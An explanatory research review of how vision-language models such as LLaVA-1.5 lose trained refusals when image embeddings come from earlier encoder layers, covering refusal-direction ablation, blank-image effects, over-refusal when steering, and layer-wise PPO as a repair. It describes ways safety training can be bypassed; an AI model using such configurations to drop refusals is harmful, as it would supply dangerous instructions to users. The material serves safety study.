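# Training refusals that survive changes to a multimodal model's layers and structure

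## How vision-language models are built, taught to refuse, and cut down

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can ask about a photograph or attach it to an unrelated request. Most open VLMs join three neural networks. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). A much smaller network, the projector, converts those vectors into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model, called the language backbone, then writes the answer. Developers train VLMs to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, with the three networks joined in one particular way, but anyone who downloads an open model can join them differently or remove parts.

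### One image and one question in LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because its parts are simple and public, and because *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) used it for safety-training experiments. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first LLaVA, which connected an existing image encoder to an existing chat model with a single matrix. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced version 1.5, which used larger images and replaced the matrix with a two-layer projector.

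Software first crops the image to a square and scales it to 336 × 336 pixels. The encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, is part of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It divides the image into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) lists this version of the encoder with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, so the encoder represents each patch as a vector of 1,024 numbers at every layer.

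A layer in such a network computes a correction to the vectors it receives and adds it to them. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, write this in a form that simplifies to

hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁)

where hᵢ is the whole table of patch vectors after layer i, and fᵢ is that layer's own computation: an attention step, which moves information between patches, and a small network that then works on each patch separately. The addition only makes sense if both terms have the same shape. Every layer from 1 to 24 therefore puts out a table of 576 × 1,024 numbers.

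By default, LLaVA-1.5 takes its image embedding from layer 23 of its vision encoder, the second-to-last. This choice began as a rule of thumb, and other model families use different layers (some versions of InternVL use the last layer, some the fourth from last). To test it, Chen and colleagues trained small LLaVA-style models using each layer in turn, and the second-to-last did best among the deep layers. They attribute this to visual detail that the final layer loses.

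The projector maps each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096. That is the width of the backbone, Vicuna-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters and, as *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (2025) notes, 32 layers. The words of the question become vectors of 4,096 numbers too, and the software joins the two sets into one sequence. A question of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) thus reaches the backbone as 616 vectors, most of them from the picture. The backbone has no separate entrance for images. It computes a probability for each possible next token, adds the chosen one to the sequence and repeats this until the answer is complete. In short:

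answer = B(P(e₂₃), t)

with e₂₃ for the image embedding from layer 23, P for the projector, t for the question and B for the backbone.

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, estimated where the information behind LLaVA-1.5's answers to six kinds of visual question comes from at each layer of the backbone. The information that only the image supplies peaked in the early layers. At the last layer it was about 6%, compared with roughly 82% for the information that only the language side supplies. None of the six tasks involved refusal. Still, a change to the image vectors enters before the backbone computes anything toward an answer.

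### Same shape, different meaning

Because all the tables have the same shape, a developer can feed the projector layer 16's output instead of layer 23's. In the formula, e₂₃ becomes e₁₆ and nothing else changes. The software raises no error, and the model still writes an answer.

LLaVA-1.5's developers, however, trained the projector only on vectors from layer 23. They first adjusted the projector alone, using 558,000 pairs of images and captions, until the backbone could produce the caption from the projected vectors. They then adjusted the projector and the backbone together on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. The encoder's weights, the numbers that training would otherwise adjust, stayed fixed throughout. The projector therefore learned to convert layer-23 vectors into word vectors, and it is of limited use for vectors from neighbouring layers.

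Chen and colleagues compared the 24 layers by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, and found three groups: layers 1 to 12, 13 to 20, and 21 to 24. The groups also differ in what they are good for. In a test of reading text in pictures, the model trained on layer 1 scored 8.0, the one on layer 16 scored 28.1, and the one on layer 23 scored 33.7. In a test of spatial relations and depth, the model trained on layer 18 scored 47.3 and the one on layer 23 scored 44.3. Each model had learned to use the layer it received, so the scores measure what information that layer holds.

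Swapping layers without retraining reduces accuracy more. Bachu and colleagues gave the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 vectors from each layer of its image encoder and tested it on VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about pictures. Accuracy averaged 74% for layers 17 to 24, 47% for layers 9 to 16 and 25% for layers 1 to 8. So the model can still largely use vectors from layers near the one it was trained on, but vectors from distant layers are much less usable.

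Bachu and colleagues attribute the safety problem to out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in training. In their account, an image embedding from the wrong layer, combined with a harmful question, puts the backbone in a region that its safety training never covered. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. It gives a reason to expect unreliable behaviour, but only measurement can show whether the model refuses more often or less.

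### How a model learns to refuse

A VLM gets most of its refusals from its language backbone. Developers rarely add much safety training for images because harmful examples that combine images and text are hard to collect (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*).

The simpler way to teach refusal is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful requests with suitable refusals and adjust the model's weights until those refusals become likely. The other common way is reinforcement learning from human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers. The model being trained then generates its own answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely,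 with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started from.

Either way, the backbone normally receives images through the encoder's default layer during training, and the encoder usually stays fixed. Bachu and colleagues also kept the projector fixed, so only the backbone could change. Under the usual set-up, the backbone learns to refuse when given layer-23 vectors, but the training doesn't penalize it for complying when given layer-16 vectors.

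Researchers can partly see a refusal inside a model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 text-only chat models. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each and recorded its activations, the vectors it computes on the way to an answer, at the token positions just after the instruction. For a given layer and position, let μ be the average activation over the harmful instructions and ν the average over the harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference of the two means:

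r = μ − ν

This yields one candidate for every layer and position, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that worked best on a further set of instructions. They then intervened on it. To erase the direction from an activation x, they replaced x with

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. With the direction erased at every layer, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests and gave unsafe answers. With r added at a single layer, they refused harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. The result held for models that had learned to refuse by supervised fine-tuning and for models trained on preferences.

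*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in the open model GPT-OSS, rather than one shared direction. The two are almost at right angles (cosine similarity 0.16), so a model can apparently represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

Both studies concern text. D'Incà and colleagues computed refusal directions from text alone and used them to steer three VLMs given images. At most layers, this produced more refusals for unsafe images than for safe ones, so the direction carries over to images. It also caused over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. At one layer of Gemma 3, the steered model refused 96.4% of requests with safe images. Activations for both safe and unsafe images lay strongly along the refusal direction, apparently just because the inputs were images. Subtracting the average activation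 for randomly coloured images separated safe from unsafe images much better.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that receive an answer judged harmful. A lower rate is safer. In many experiments on altered models, the "attack" is a plain harmful question with no trick added.

Software usually judges whether a model's output is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that test language models for harmful output. About half used a purpose-built classifier, most often a version of Llama Guard, and nearly as many used a general language model as judge; only 13 used human annotators. The original *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is a seven-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on labelled prompts and responses. It takes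 a list of harm categories and a conversation, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" with any categories violated.

The measured ASR depends a good deal on the judge. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 responses from two text-only models to eight automatic judges. The ASR for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of the judges disagreed about which model was weaker. Llama Guard 3 missed only 3 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had marked as successful attacks, but it counted 20 others that the annotator had not. Bachu and colleagues found similar errors with the original Llama Guard. It labelled a reply unsafe when the model had only agreed that it could make a bomb from household items, and it once labelled a single Cyrillic letter unsafe.

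ASRs are therefore safest to compare when the same judge has scored responses to the same prompts before and after a change. ASR also needs to be paired with another measure, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, and a model too damaged to write a sentence may have one close to zero.

### Four kinds of change

Early exit is meant to speed up a model by stopping the image encoder at an intermediate layer and passing on that layer's output. Exiting at layer 16 in LLaVA-1.5 skips seven of the 23 encoder layers the model needs, but the backbone still receives 576 image vectors and does as much computation as before. The backbone does more computation than the encoder, and developers can reduce that computation by discarding some of the vectors. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) keeps 192, 128 or 64 of them.

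A developer may also run the full encoder but take the embedding from a different layer, or from several at once, to try to improve the model's vision. Chen and colleagues combined shallow, middle and deep layers and outperformed both single layers and earlier ways of combining layers on 9 of 10 datasets. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) draws on every fourth layer of the CLIP encoder. Its fine-tuning on about 1.4 million image instructions trains the backbone to use the new vectors. Whether refusals carry over to these vectors depends on what such fine-tuning data contain.

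Pruning removes parts of the network to save memory and computation. The most fine-grained pruning sets individual weights to zero, which helps only if the software can skip the zeros. Coarser pruning removes whole neurons or attention heads, the parallel units that carry out a layer's attention step.

Removing whole layers is coarser still. Like early exit, it is possible because each layer adds a correction to a table of constant shape, so the next layer can run even when the one before it is removed. *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring* (Bernstein, 2025), a news article from the University of California, Riverside, reports that developers often skip layers when they move open models from data centres to phones and cars, where memory and power are limited. The article names no product that does this and is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

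These changes could break a refusal in two ways. With early exit or a new embedding source, the backbone can keep the weights that learned to refuse but receive unfamiliar vectors. Pruning can remove some of the weights behind the refusal, so the refusal could fail even on ordinary input. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. In both cases, the question is whether a refusal learned in one configuration holds in another. For early exit, Bachu and colleagues found that harmful answers become more frequent even though no weight has changed.

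## What happens to refusals when the image encoder is cut short

Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues first reported this effect in *Unfair Alignment* (2024), in two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. They expanded the study into *Layer-wise Alignment*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 and added another model (LLaVA-NeXT), more test data and a training method meant to repair the problem. They named the effect ICET, for Image enCoder Early-exiT. ICET-16 means an exit at layer 16.

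### Harmless pictures and harmful requests

Each trial pairs a harmless picture with a harmful written request. The researchers keep the picture, request and weights fixed and change only which encoder layer feeds the projector. Any change in the answer must then come from the image vectors, apart from chance in how the model picks its words. Given a picture of a city skyline and a request for help with making a bomb, LLaVA-1.5 refused at its default layer but began to list materials when the projector used layer 9 or 15. LLaVA-NeXT refused a request about drug equipment at its default layer but complied with it at layers 10 and 12.

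The main test set, which Bachu and colleagues call custom prompts, has 100 pairs. They combined each of ten requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, with each of ten pictures from the internet, such as a television, an aeroplane and a sunflower. To connect the two, they added a phrase such as "in this city" to each request. The requests concern weapons, drugs and sexual harassment, and some differ by only a few words. Because each request appears in ten pairs, a change in how the model handles one request can move the ASR by ten points.

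The ICML version adds a set that pairs AdvBench requests with everyday photographs from MS-COCO. It also adds the harmful requests in miniJailbreak-V28K, a smaller version of a public jailbreak benchmark. The images in that benchmark include natural photographs, generated images and visual noise.

Bachu and colleagues used software to score the answers in three ways. They calculated the ASR from Llama Guard's labels. Perspective API, a public tool for rating online comments, scored toxicity based on features such as insults, threats and sexual content. A reward model built on the small language model GPT-2 gave higher scores to better answers. They then averaged each measure over groups of exit layers, which for LLaVA-1.5 are layers 1 to 8 (early), 9 to 16 (middle) and 17 to 24 (late).

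### Results by exit layer

These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 before any layer-wise training:

| Measure | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR by Llama Guard, custom prompts (%) | 75.38 | 70.00 | 48.50 |
| ASR by human raters, custom prompts (%) | 29.54 | 55.10 | 66.00 |
| ASR by human raters, AdvBench with MS-COCO (%) | 39.70 | 83.33 | 64.38 |
| Toxicity score, custom prompts | 8.24 | 12.90 | 11.00 |
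| Reward score, custom prompts (higher is better) | 0.57 | −0.34 | −0.52 |
| Refusals of harmless questions (%) | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Accuracy on VQA-v2 picture questions (%) | 24.80 | 47.25 | 74.14 |

The model gives harmful answers more often the earlier the exit, as measured by Llama Guard. But ICET is a claim that harmful answers increase relative to the default layer, and the table has no column for that layer. Bachu and colleagues plot the default layer's ASR but give numbers only for the group averages.

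The default layer's ASR can be bounded using the 2024 version, which reports the highest ASR of any single layer in each group as well as the average. For the late group in LLaVA-1.5, the average was 21.4% and the highest was 33%. The stated ranges place the default layer in that group, so its ASR was at most 33%. Early exits averaged 50.0% and middle exits 46.6%, so by Llama Guard's scoring, they were at least 17 and 13.6 points above the default.

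The ASRs in the 2024 version are 23 to 27 points lower than those in the ICML version for the same model and the same kind of test set, though the layers rank in the same order. The toxicity scores in the two versions are nearly identical, so the answers were probably the same and the judge, or its settings, had changed.

Llama 3.2 Vision, whose encoder has more layers, behaved differently. In the 2024 scoring, its ASR averaged 13.7% for exits 1 to 10, 0.4% for exits 11 to 20 and 1.3% for exits 21 to 32. One of the first ten exits reached 58%, and the other nine averaged about 9%. Most exits therefore had almost no effect on this model's refusals. Bachu and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama 3.2 had safety training with images, whereas only the language backbone of LLaVA-1.5 had any safety training. That may well be right, but the two models also have different encoders and backbones,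 so we can't tell from comparing them which difference is responsible.

### People and software rank the layers differently

Three volunteers also rated answers from LLaVA-1.5. They did not know which exit layer had produced an answer or whether the model had been through the layer-wise training. Each rated 200 answers as harmful (1), not harmful (0) or unsure (0.5). Their ratings agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

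On the custom prompts, the volunteers' ratings reverse Llama Guard's order. They judged early exits the least harmful (29.54%) and late exits the most harmful (66.00%). With the MS-COCO photographs, they judged middle exits the most harmful and early exits again the least. Bachu and colleagues present the human ratings as agreeing with the automatic ones. Both do show a drop in harmful answers after training, but they rank the layers differently before it.

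The largest disagreement is over the early exits, where Llama Guard's figure is 46 points higher than the volunteers'. The most likely cause is that early exits sometimes lead to incomplete or incoherent answers, as Bachu and colleagues report. A person can see that a muddled answer to a request for bomb-making instructions would help nobody, but Llama Guard tends to label an answer "unsafe" when the request is dangerous and the answer isn't a refusal. At exit 7, for example, LLaVA-1.5 only agreed that it could make a bomb, while at exit 17 it started to name household items. Llama Guard gave both answers the same label, but the reward model scored the first 0.167 and the second −1.33.

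An answer from Llama 3.2 has the same problem. The picture showed a television, and the request was for a website about making drug pipes. At exit 5, the model replied that the picture was a photograph of a person holding such a pipe. Bachu and colleagues list this reply among the harmful responses, but it contains no instructions. It seems more likely that the model could not make out the picture and guessed what it showed from the wording of the request.

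Toxicity scores have a different weakness in that they depend heavily on individual words. A polite refusal that repeated the subject of the request scored 42, while a bare "I'm sorry" scored 1.7. Fluent answers that stay on the subject therefore score high whether they refuse or comply. Late exits produce more fluent answers, so the low toxicity of early exits is weak evidence that they are safe.

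The reward scores rank the layers in the same order as the volunteers did on the custom prompts, with late exits worst. This supports the human ratings only weakly, because the reward model was trained on well-formed answers, and Bachu and colleagues doubt that it can score incoherent ones properly.

It does matter for their formal definition of ICET, however, which they state in terms of reward:

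ICET vulnerability at layer l = E[ Σ ( J(π\*) − J(π) ) ]

Here π is the model when it receives vectors from layer l, π\* is the best possible model for that same input, J is the expected reward, and the sum runs over time steps. The formula does not include the default layer, so it measures how far a model falls short of the best attainable behaviour at a given layer, not how much worse that layer is than the default. Since average reward was 0.57 for early exits and −0.52 for late ones, the shortfall is largest at the late exits, unless the best attainable reward differs greatly between layers.

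If the 200 answers that volunteers rated were spread evenly over the two test sets, the three layer groups and the two states of the model, each human figure in the table rests on about 17 answers. A sample that small could explain the gap at late exits, where the volunteers' figure is higher than Llama Guard's (66% against 48.5%), but not the larger gap at early exits (75% against 30%). It also makes the order of the middle and late groups uncertain.

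The 2024 version concluded that late layers are "better safety aligned" than early and middle ones. The human ratings don't support this. Between about half and two thirds of the answers at late exits were harmful, depending on who judged them, and those answers were coherent enough to be useful. At exit 22, one layer before the default, LLaVA-1.5 gave advice on harassing women that drew on the scenery in the picture. It had refused the same request at the default layer. This is only one example, and the model may already have been close to answering that request, but the failure is more worrying than a garbled reply from layer 5.

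### An unreadable picture

A simpler explanation for the early-exit results is that the backbone may have been effectively unable to interpret the image. When the encoder exited at layers 1 to 8, accuracy on the ordinary picture questions in VQA-v2 was 25%. A model can reach that by guessing, because many of the questions have yes-or-no answers.

Shallow and middle layers hold usable information. The models that Chen and colleagues trained on shallow or middle layers counted and located objects better than those trained on deep layers.

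An unreadable picture might weaken refusals by itself. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar possibility in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They gave 17 open VLMs 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, first as text alone and then with a plain white image or a photograph attached. Some models have a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off, so there were 22 settings in all. Every model used its normal encoder layer.

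To interpret the results they borrowed a method from the study of perception. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The value d′ measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The value c is the refusal threshold, and the model refuses less overall when c is higher.

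One of the models was Clean, a version of LLaVA-1.5 released with the safety dataset VLGuard. With text alone, it refused 61.8% of the harmful requests and 20.9% of the harmless ones. With the blank image, these rates fell to 29.3% and 4.8%. Both fell by about 0.85 in z units, so the model's overall tendency to refuse dropped while d′, which measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, hardly changed.

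Attaching any image at all can halve a LLaVA model's refusals, which makes the missing text-only condition in the ICET experiment more important. The comparison between a blank image and a real photograph is the most relevant to early exits, because an early exit turns a readable picture into an unreadable one. In the Clean version, the photograph lowered refusals by 0.66 and the blank image by 0.85. In Mixed, another VLGuard version of LLaVA-1.5, the photograph raised refusals by 0.69 and the blank image by 0.48. In both versions, refusals were about 0.2 lower with the blank image than with the photograph.

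A shift of 0.2 is small. For the Clean version, it is the difference between refusing about 36% and 29% of harmful requests, while the rise Llama Guard measured at early exits was at least 17 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different model versions, requests and judges. It suggests that losing the picture's content could account for part of ICET in LLaVA-1.5, but probably not all of it.

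The two studies may also differ in whether refusals of harmful and harmless requests move together. Zhang and colleagues found 14 settings in which the blank image clearly changed both, and in all 14 they moved in the same direction. Bachu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 150 harmless questions that sound dangerous (how to kill a Python process, for instance) with MS-COCO photographs. The model refused 8.4% of the time with early exits and 2.9% with late exits. If Llama Guard's ASRs are right, early exits make the model answer more harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones, so it would be separating the two less well. If the volunteers are right, early exits produce fewer harmful answers and more refusals of harmless questions, which looks more like a general move away from answering. The refusal count came from matching standard phrases, which may also have picked up apologies from a confused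 model.

### Harmful information in the encoder

Bachu and colleagues offer two explanations for ICET. The abstract of the ICML version attributes it to an "uneven distribution of harmful information" across the layers of the image encoder. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because the pictures show skylines and televisions. The encoder never receives the written request, so it processes a given picture the same way whether the request is for a recipe or for bomb-making instructions. Anything dangerous in the answer has to come from the request and from what the backbone learned in training.

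If "harmful information" is used more loosely to mean whatever in a layer's vectors makes harmful answers more likely, the phrase only restates the finding. For the phrase to add anything, someone would need to measure that property in the vectors, without looking at the answers, and show that it predicts which exits fail. The experiment doesn't do this.

An early exit in LLaVA-1.5 skips layers of the CLIP image encoder, which had no training in refusal, but still runs every layer of the backbone, which was trained to refuse. Bachu and colleagues tell a general audience that the model is stopped partway through its reasoning, before it applies its safety mechanisms, but this description is misleading for LLaVA-1.5.

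### Unfamiliar vectors

The other explanation, that the image vectors are out of distribution for the backbone, fits the machinery much better, since nothing in training required the refusals to hold for such vectors. The simplest version of this account predicts that harmful answers become more common with distance from the default layer. Llama Guard's figures follow that prediction and the human ratings do not. The account can survive the human ratings if an unfamiliar vector does two things at once, weakening the model's refusals and also its ability to write a useful answer. Roughly,

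share of harmful answers = share not refused × share of those answers that have harmful content

Moving to an earlier exit would raise the first factor and lower the second. Their product could then peak at the middle or late exits, as it did for the volunteers, while a classifier that counts almost any non-refusal as unsafe would mostly follow the first factor and keep rising as the exit moved earlier. This is only a hypothesis, but it would reconcile the two sets of figures. Counting plain refusals of the harmful requests at each layer would be an easy way to check whether the first factor does rise at earlier exits.

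"Out of distribution" is also a loose term. It covers vectors that carry no usable information about the picture, vectors of an unusual size, and vectors that the backbone treats as something definite but wrong. Knowing that a vector is out of distribution also isn't enough to predict whether the model will become stricter or looser. Even a blank image, which the software handles as an ordinary input, made 10 of the 22 settings tested by Zhang and colleagues stricter and 7 looser.

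### Experiments that could decide between them

A few additions to the original experiment would separate these accounts.

- Send the request with no image. This gives the rate at which the backbone refuses when there are no image vectors, and shows how much of the failure any image would cause.
- Send a blank image through the default layer. The vectors then come from the layer the projector knows, but they carry no content. If the ASR rises as far as it does at layer 8, an unreadable picture is enough to explain the early exits.
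- Replace the layer-8 vectors with random ones that have the same average and spread. These are just as unfamiliar and contain nothing from the encoder. If the model fails equally often, there is no need to suppose that harmful information is stored in layer 8.
- Keep the layer-8 vectors but shuffle their order, or take them from a different picture. If the ASR stays the same, the content of the particular picture plays no part.
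- Train a new projector for layer 8 on ordinary captions, with no examples of refusal, and leave the backbone alone. If refusals return once the vectors are readable, the mismatch between layer and projector was the cause. If they don't, something about the layer's content matters after all.

Bachu and colleagues ran none of these experiments. Their third test set draws on a benchmark that includes noise pictures, but they do not report results for those pictures separately. Zhang and colleagues ran the text-only and blank-image conditions, but without early exits. Chen and colleagues came close to the last experiment when they trained models on single layers, but they also trained the backbone on the new vectors, and their published tests measure accuracy, not refusal.

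Zhang and colleagues blocked the later positions in the sequence from attending to the image vectors, so the vectors were present but the rest of the computation could not use them. This removed all or part of the blank image's effect in four of the five models they tried. Applying the same method to an early exit would also show whether the backbone has to attend to the strange vectors for its refusals to fail.

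### Newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of ICET or measured it in any model newer than Llama 3.2. Recent work suggests that its effect could differ between models. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a blank image raised refusals of harmless requests from 40.0% to 74.1%. In MiMo-VL-7B with its reasoning mode on, it lowered refusals of harmful requests from 90.7% to 71.0%. Zhang and colleagues found no clear shift in Qwen3.5-9B. An early exit is a different intervention from a blank image, but these models evidently respond differently to an uninformative picture, so a result from LLaVA-1.5 is a poor guide to how they would behave.

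Developers have a growing reason to change the layer. In *Seeing Before Answering*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried every encoder layer in two video models, LLaVA-Video and Video-LLaVA, without retraining them. On seven image and video benchmarks, another layer beat the default in 13 of 14 cases. The gains were small, from 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, and the best layer was always within three layers of the default. Liu and colleagues also propose a way to find good candidate layers from 100 unlabelled examples, so switching layers takes little work.

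They measured accuracy but not safety. They recommend the late layers, where a model can still read the picture and where the volunteers judged about two thirds of LLaVA-1.5's answers to harmful requests to be harmful. An exit at layer 4 would ruin most applications, so a developer would notice at once. A loss of refusals would be much easier to miss with an exit two layers early, because the model could still pass every accuracy test.

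## Layer-wise PPO: training refusals on intermediate image embeddings

If LLaVA-1.5 answers harmful requests at layer 16 because its safety training never included layer-16 vectors, the obvious remedy is to include them. Bachu and colleagues do this with layer-wise proximal policy optimization (L-PPO), which changes one input to the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO.

### A reward learned from comparisons

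PPO needs a number for how good each answer is. Bachu and colleagues get it from a reward model built on GPT-2, which they trained on HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 prompts with responses and human preferences. In the standard formulation, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores sets the probability that a person would prefer answer a to answer b:

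P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Training adjusts the reward model until it gives a high probability to the answers people chose. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, while an answer that scores 1.5 higher than the other has an 82% probability. The reward model scores LLaVA-1.5's bare agreement that it could make a bomb about 1.5 higher than its more dangerous reply, which starts a list of household items, though neither is a refusal.

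The preferences in HH-RLHF cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the score mixes the two. GPT-2 also takes only text as input, so the score cannot measure whether an answer describes the picture correctly.

### One round of training

The training requests come from RedTeam-2K, a set of harmful queries covering 16 safety policies. Bachu and colleagues pair them with images from the same benchmark family as their miniJailbreak-V28K test set. In each round, the model first answers a batch of these pairs. PPO can therefore correct the model's own mistakes, whereas supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of refusals written by someone else.

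Each answer then receives its reward score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

R = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the picture and request, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before training. The logarithm, averaged over many answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The weight β started at 0.2, and the software adjusted it during training to keep the divergence near a target. For example, if an answer scored 0.9 and was 4.5 times as likely as under the original model, the logarithm would be about 1.5 and R would be about 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.6. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward any string of words that GPT-2 happened to score highly.

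One score for a whole answer doesn't show which words earned it. PPO therefore trains a second predictor, the value function V, to estimate the reward still to come at each point in the answer. The error in that estimate at token t is

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

and the advantage of the token adds up this error and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. When the setting λ is 0, the advantage depends only on the next prediction, which is steady but carries over any error in V. Raising λ to 1 makes the advantage depend on everything that followed, which removes that error but adds noise. A positive advantage means the answer went better than expected from that token on.

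### The clipped update

Suppose V is −0.5 after a request for bomb-making instructions. If the model begins with an apology and V rises to 0.5, the apology has an advantage of about +1. If it begins with "To make" and V falls to −1.5, that opening has an advantage of about −1. PPO should make the apology more likely and "To make" less likely, but not by too much at once, because both estimates come from a small batch of answers.

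Let q be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the batch. With a clip range c, the loss for the token is

loss = −min( qA, clip(q, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A )

where clip() replaces any q outside the range with the nearest limit. Training minimizes this loss. (The algorithm listing for L-PPO speaks of maximizing, but the equation it refers to is a loss, so lower is better.)

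The numbers below are illustrative, for a token that started at a probability of 10%, with c = 0.2:

| Advantage | New probability | q | qA | Clipped q × A | Loss | Further push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 11% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | up |
| +1 | 15% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.2 | none |
| −1 | 9% | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | down |
| −1 | 5% | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.8 | none |
| −1 | 15% | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | 1.5 | down |

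Training stops raising a good token's probability once it passes 12%, and stops lowering a bad token's once it falls below 8%, because the loss no longer changes beyond those points. The last row shows a bad token that has become more likely, perhaps as a side effect of changes to other tokens. The minimum there is the unclipped term, so training keeps lowering the token's probability.

The full loss also includes the value function's prediction error, weighted by 0.1. Bachu and colleagues make 20 to 30 passes over each mini-batch.

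### The one change, and the weights it affects

Ordinary PPO for a VLM trains the backbone to write answer y given the default image embedding and the question, π(y | P(e₂₃), t) in LLaVA-1.5. L-PPO trains it on

π(y | P(eₗ), t)

where eₗ is the embedding from a chosen layer l. The model writes its answers with that embedding, and the update uses the same one. The reward, penalty, advantage and clipping stay as they were.

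The image encoder, the projector and the backbone's original weights stay frozen. Training changes only low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small matrices, U and V. The backbone uses W + 2UV in place of a weight matrix W, where U has 8 columns and V has 8 rows. For a square matrix of the backbone's width, 4,096, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million frozen ones in W. Two to four graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each were enough for training.

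Because the projector is frozen, L-PPO can't make layer-8 vectors any easier to read. It can only change how the backbone responds to them.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5

Bachu and colleagues measured ICET in three models but trained only LLaVA-1.5. The table gives the attack success rate in percent before and after L-PPO, averaged over the exit layers in each group.

| Test set and judge | Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 | Average |
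|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom prompts, Llama Guard | 75.38 → 45.15 | 70.00 → 47.50 | 48.50 → 21.25 | 64.62 → 37.96 |
| Held-out red-team queries, Llama Guard | 53.79 → 18.40 | 49.33 → 9.57 | 48.62 → 3.53 | 50.58 → 10.50 |
| AdvBench with MS-COCO, Llama Guard | 83.33 → 67.89 | 53.53 → 37.78 | 51.20 → 21.60 | 62.68 → 42.42 |
| Custom prompts, volunteers | 29.54 → 17.50 | 55.10 → 20.00 | 66.00 → 12.72 | 50.21 → 16.74 |
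| AdvBench with MS-COCO, volunteers | 39.70 → 26.86 | 83.33 → 16.66 | 64.38 → 9.85 | 62.47 → 17.79 |

The ASR fell in every group, whoever judged the answers. The volunteers rated few answers per group, but the average for the custom prompts probably rests on about 50 answers before training and 50 after. With that many answers, a drop in ASR from a half to a sixth is unlikely to be due to chance.

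L-PPO reduced harmful answers more when the test resembled the training data. As judged by Llama Guard, it removed about four fifths of the harmful answers to the held-out red-team queries, which are new requests of a familiar kind, but only about a third of those to AdvBench requests with everyday photographs. The AdvBench result may slightly overstate the method's effect, because RedTeam-2K takes some of its queries from AdvBench and the training data may therefore have included some of the test requests.

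The late exits, which a developer is most likely to use, improved most in absolute terms on the held-out queries and AdvBench, and the volunteers found the same on the custom prompts. Bachu and colleagues attribute the weaker results at early exits to the reward model's trouble with incoherent answers. The reward scores on the custom prompts fit this explanation. The average rose from −0.52 to 0.90 at late exits, but only from 0.57 to 0.62 at early exits. PPO had little reward left to gain at the early exits, even though Llama Guard was still flagging three quarters of the answers there.

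The reward score is the least informative of the measures for comparing the model before and after training, because L-PPO trains the model to increase it, though Bachu and colleagues consider it the most suitable. Toxicity scores, which were not used in training, fell from 10.71 to 6.24 on average.

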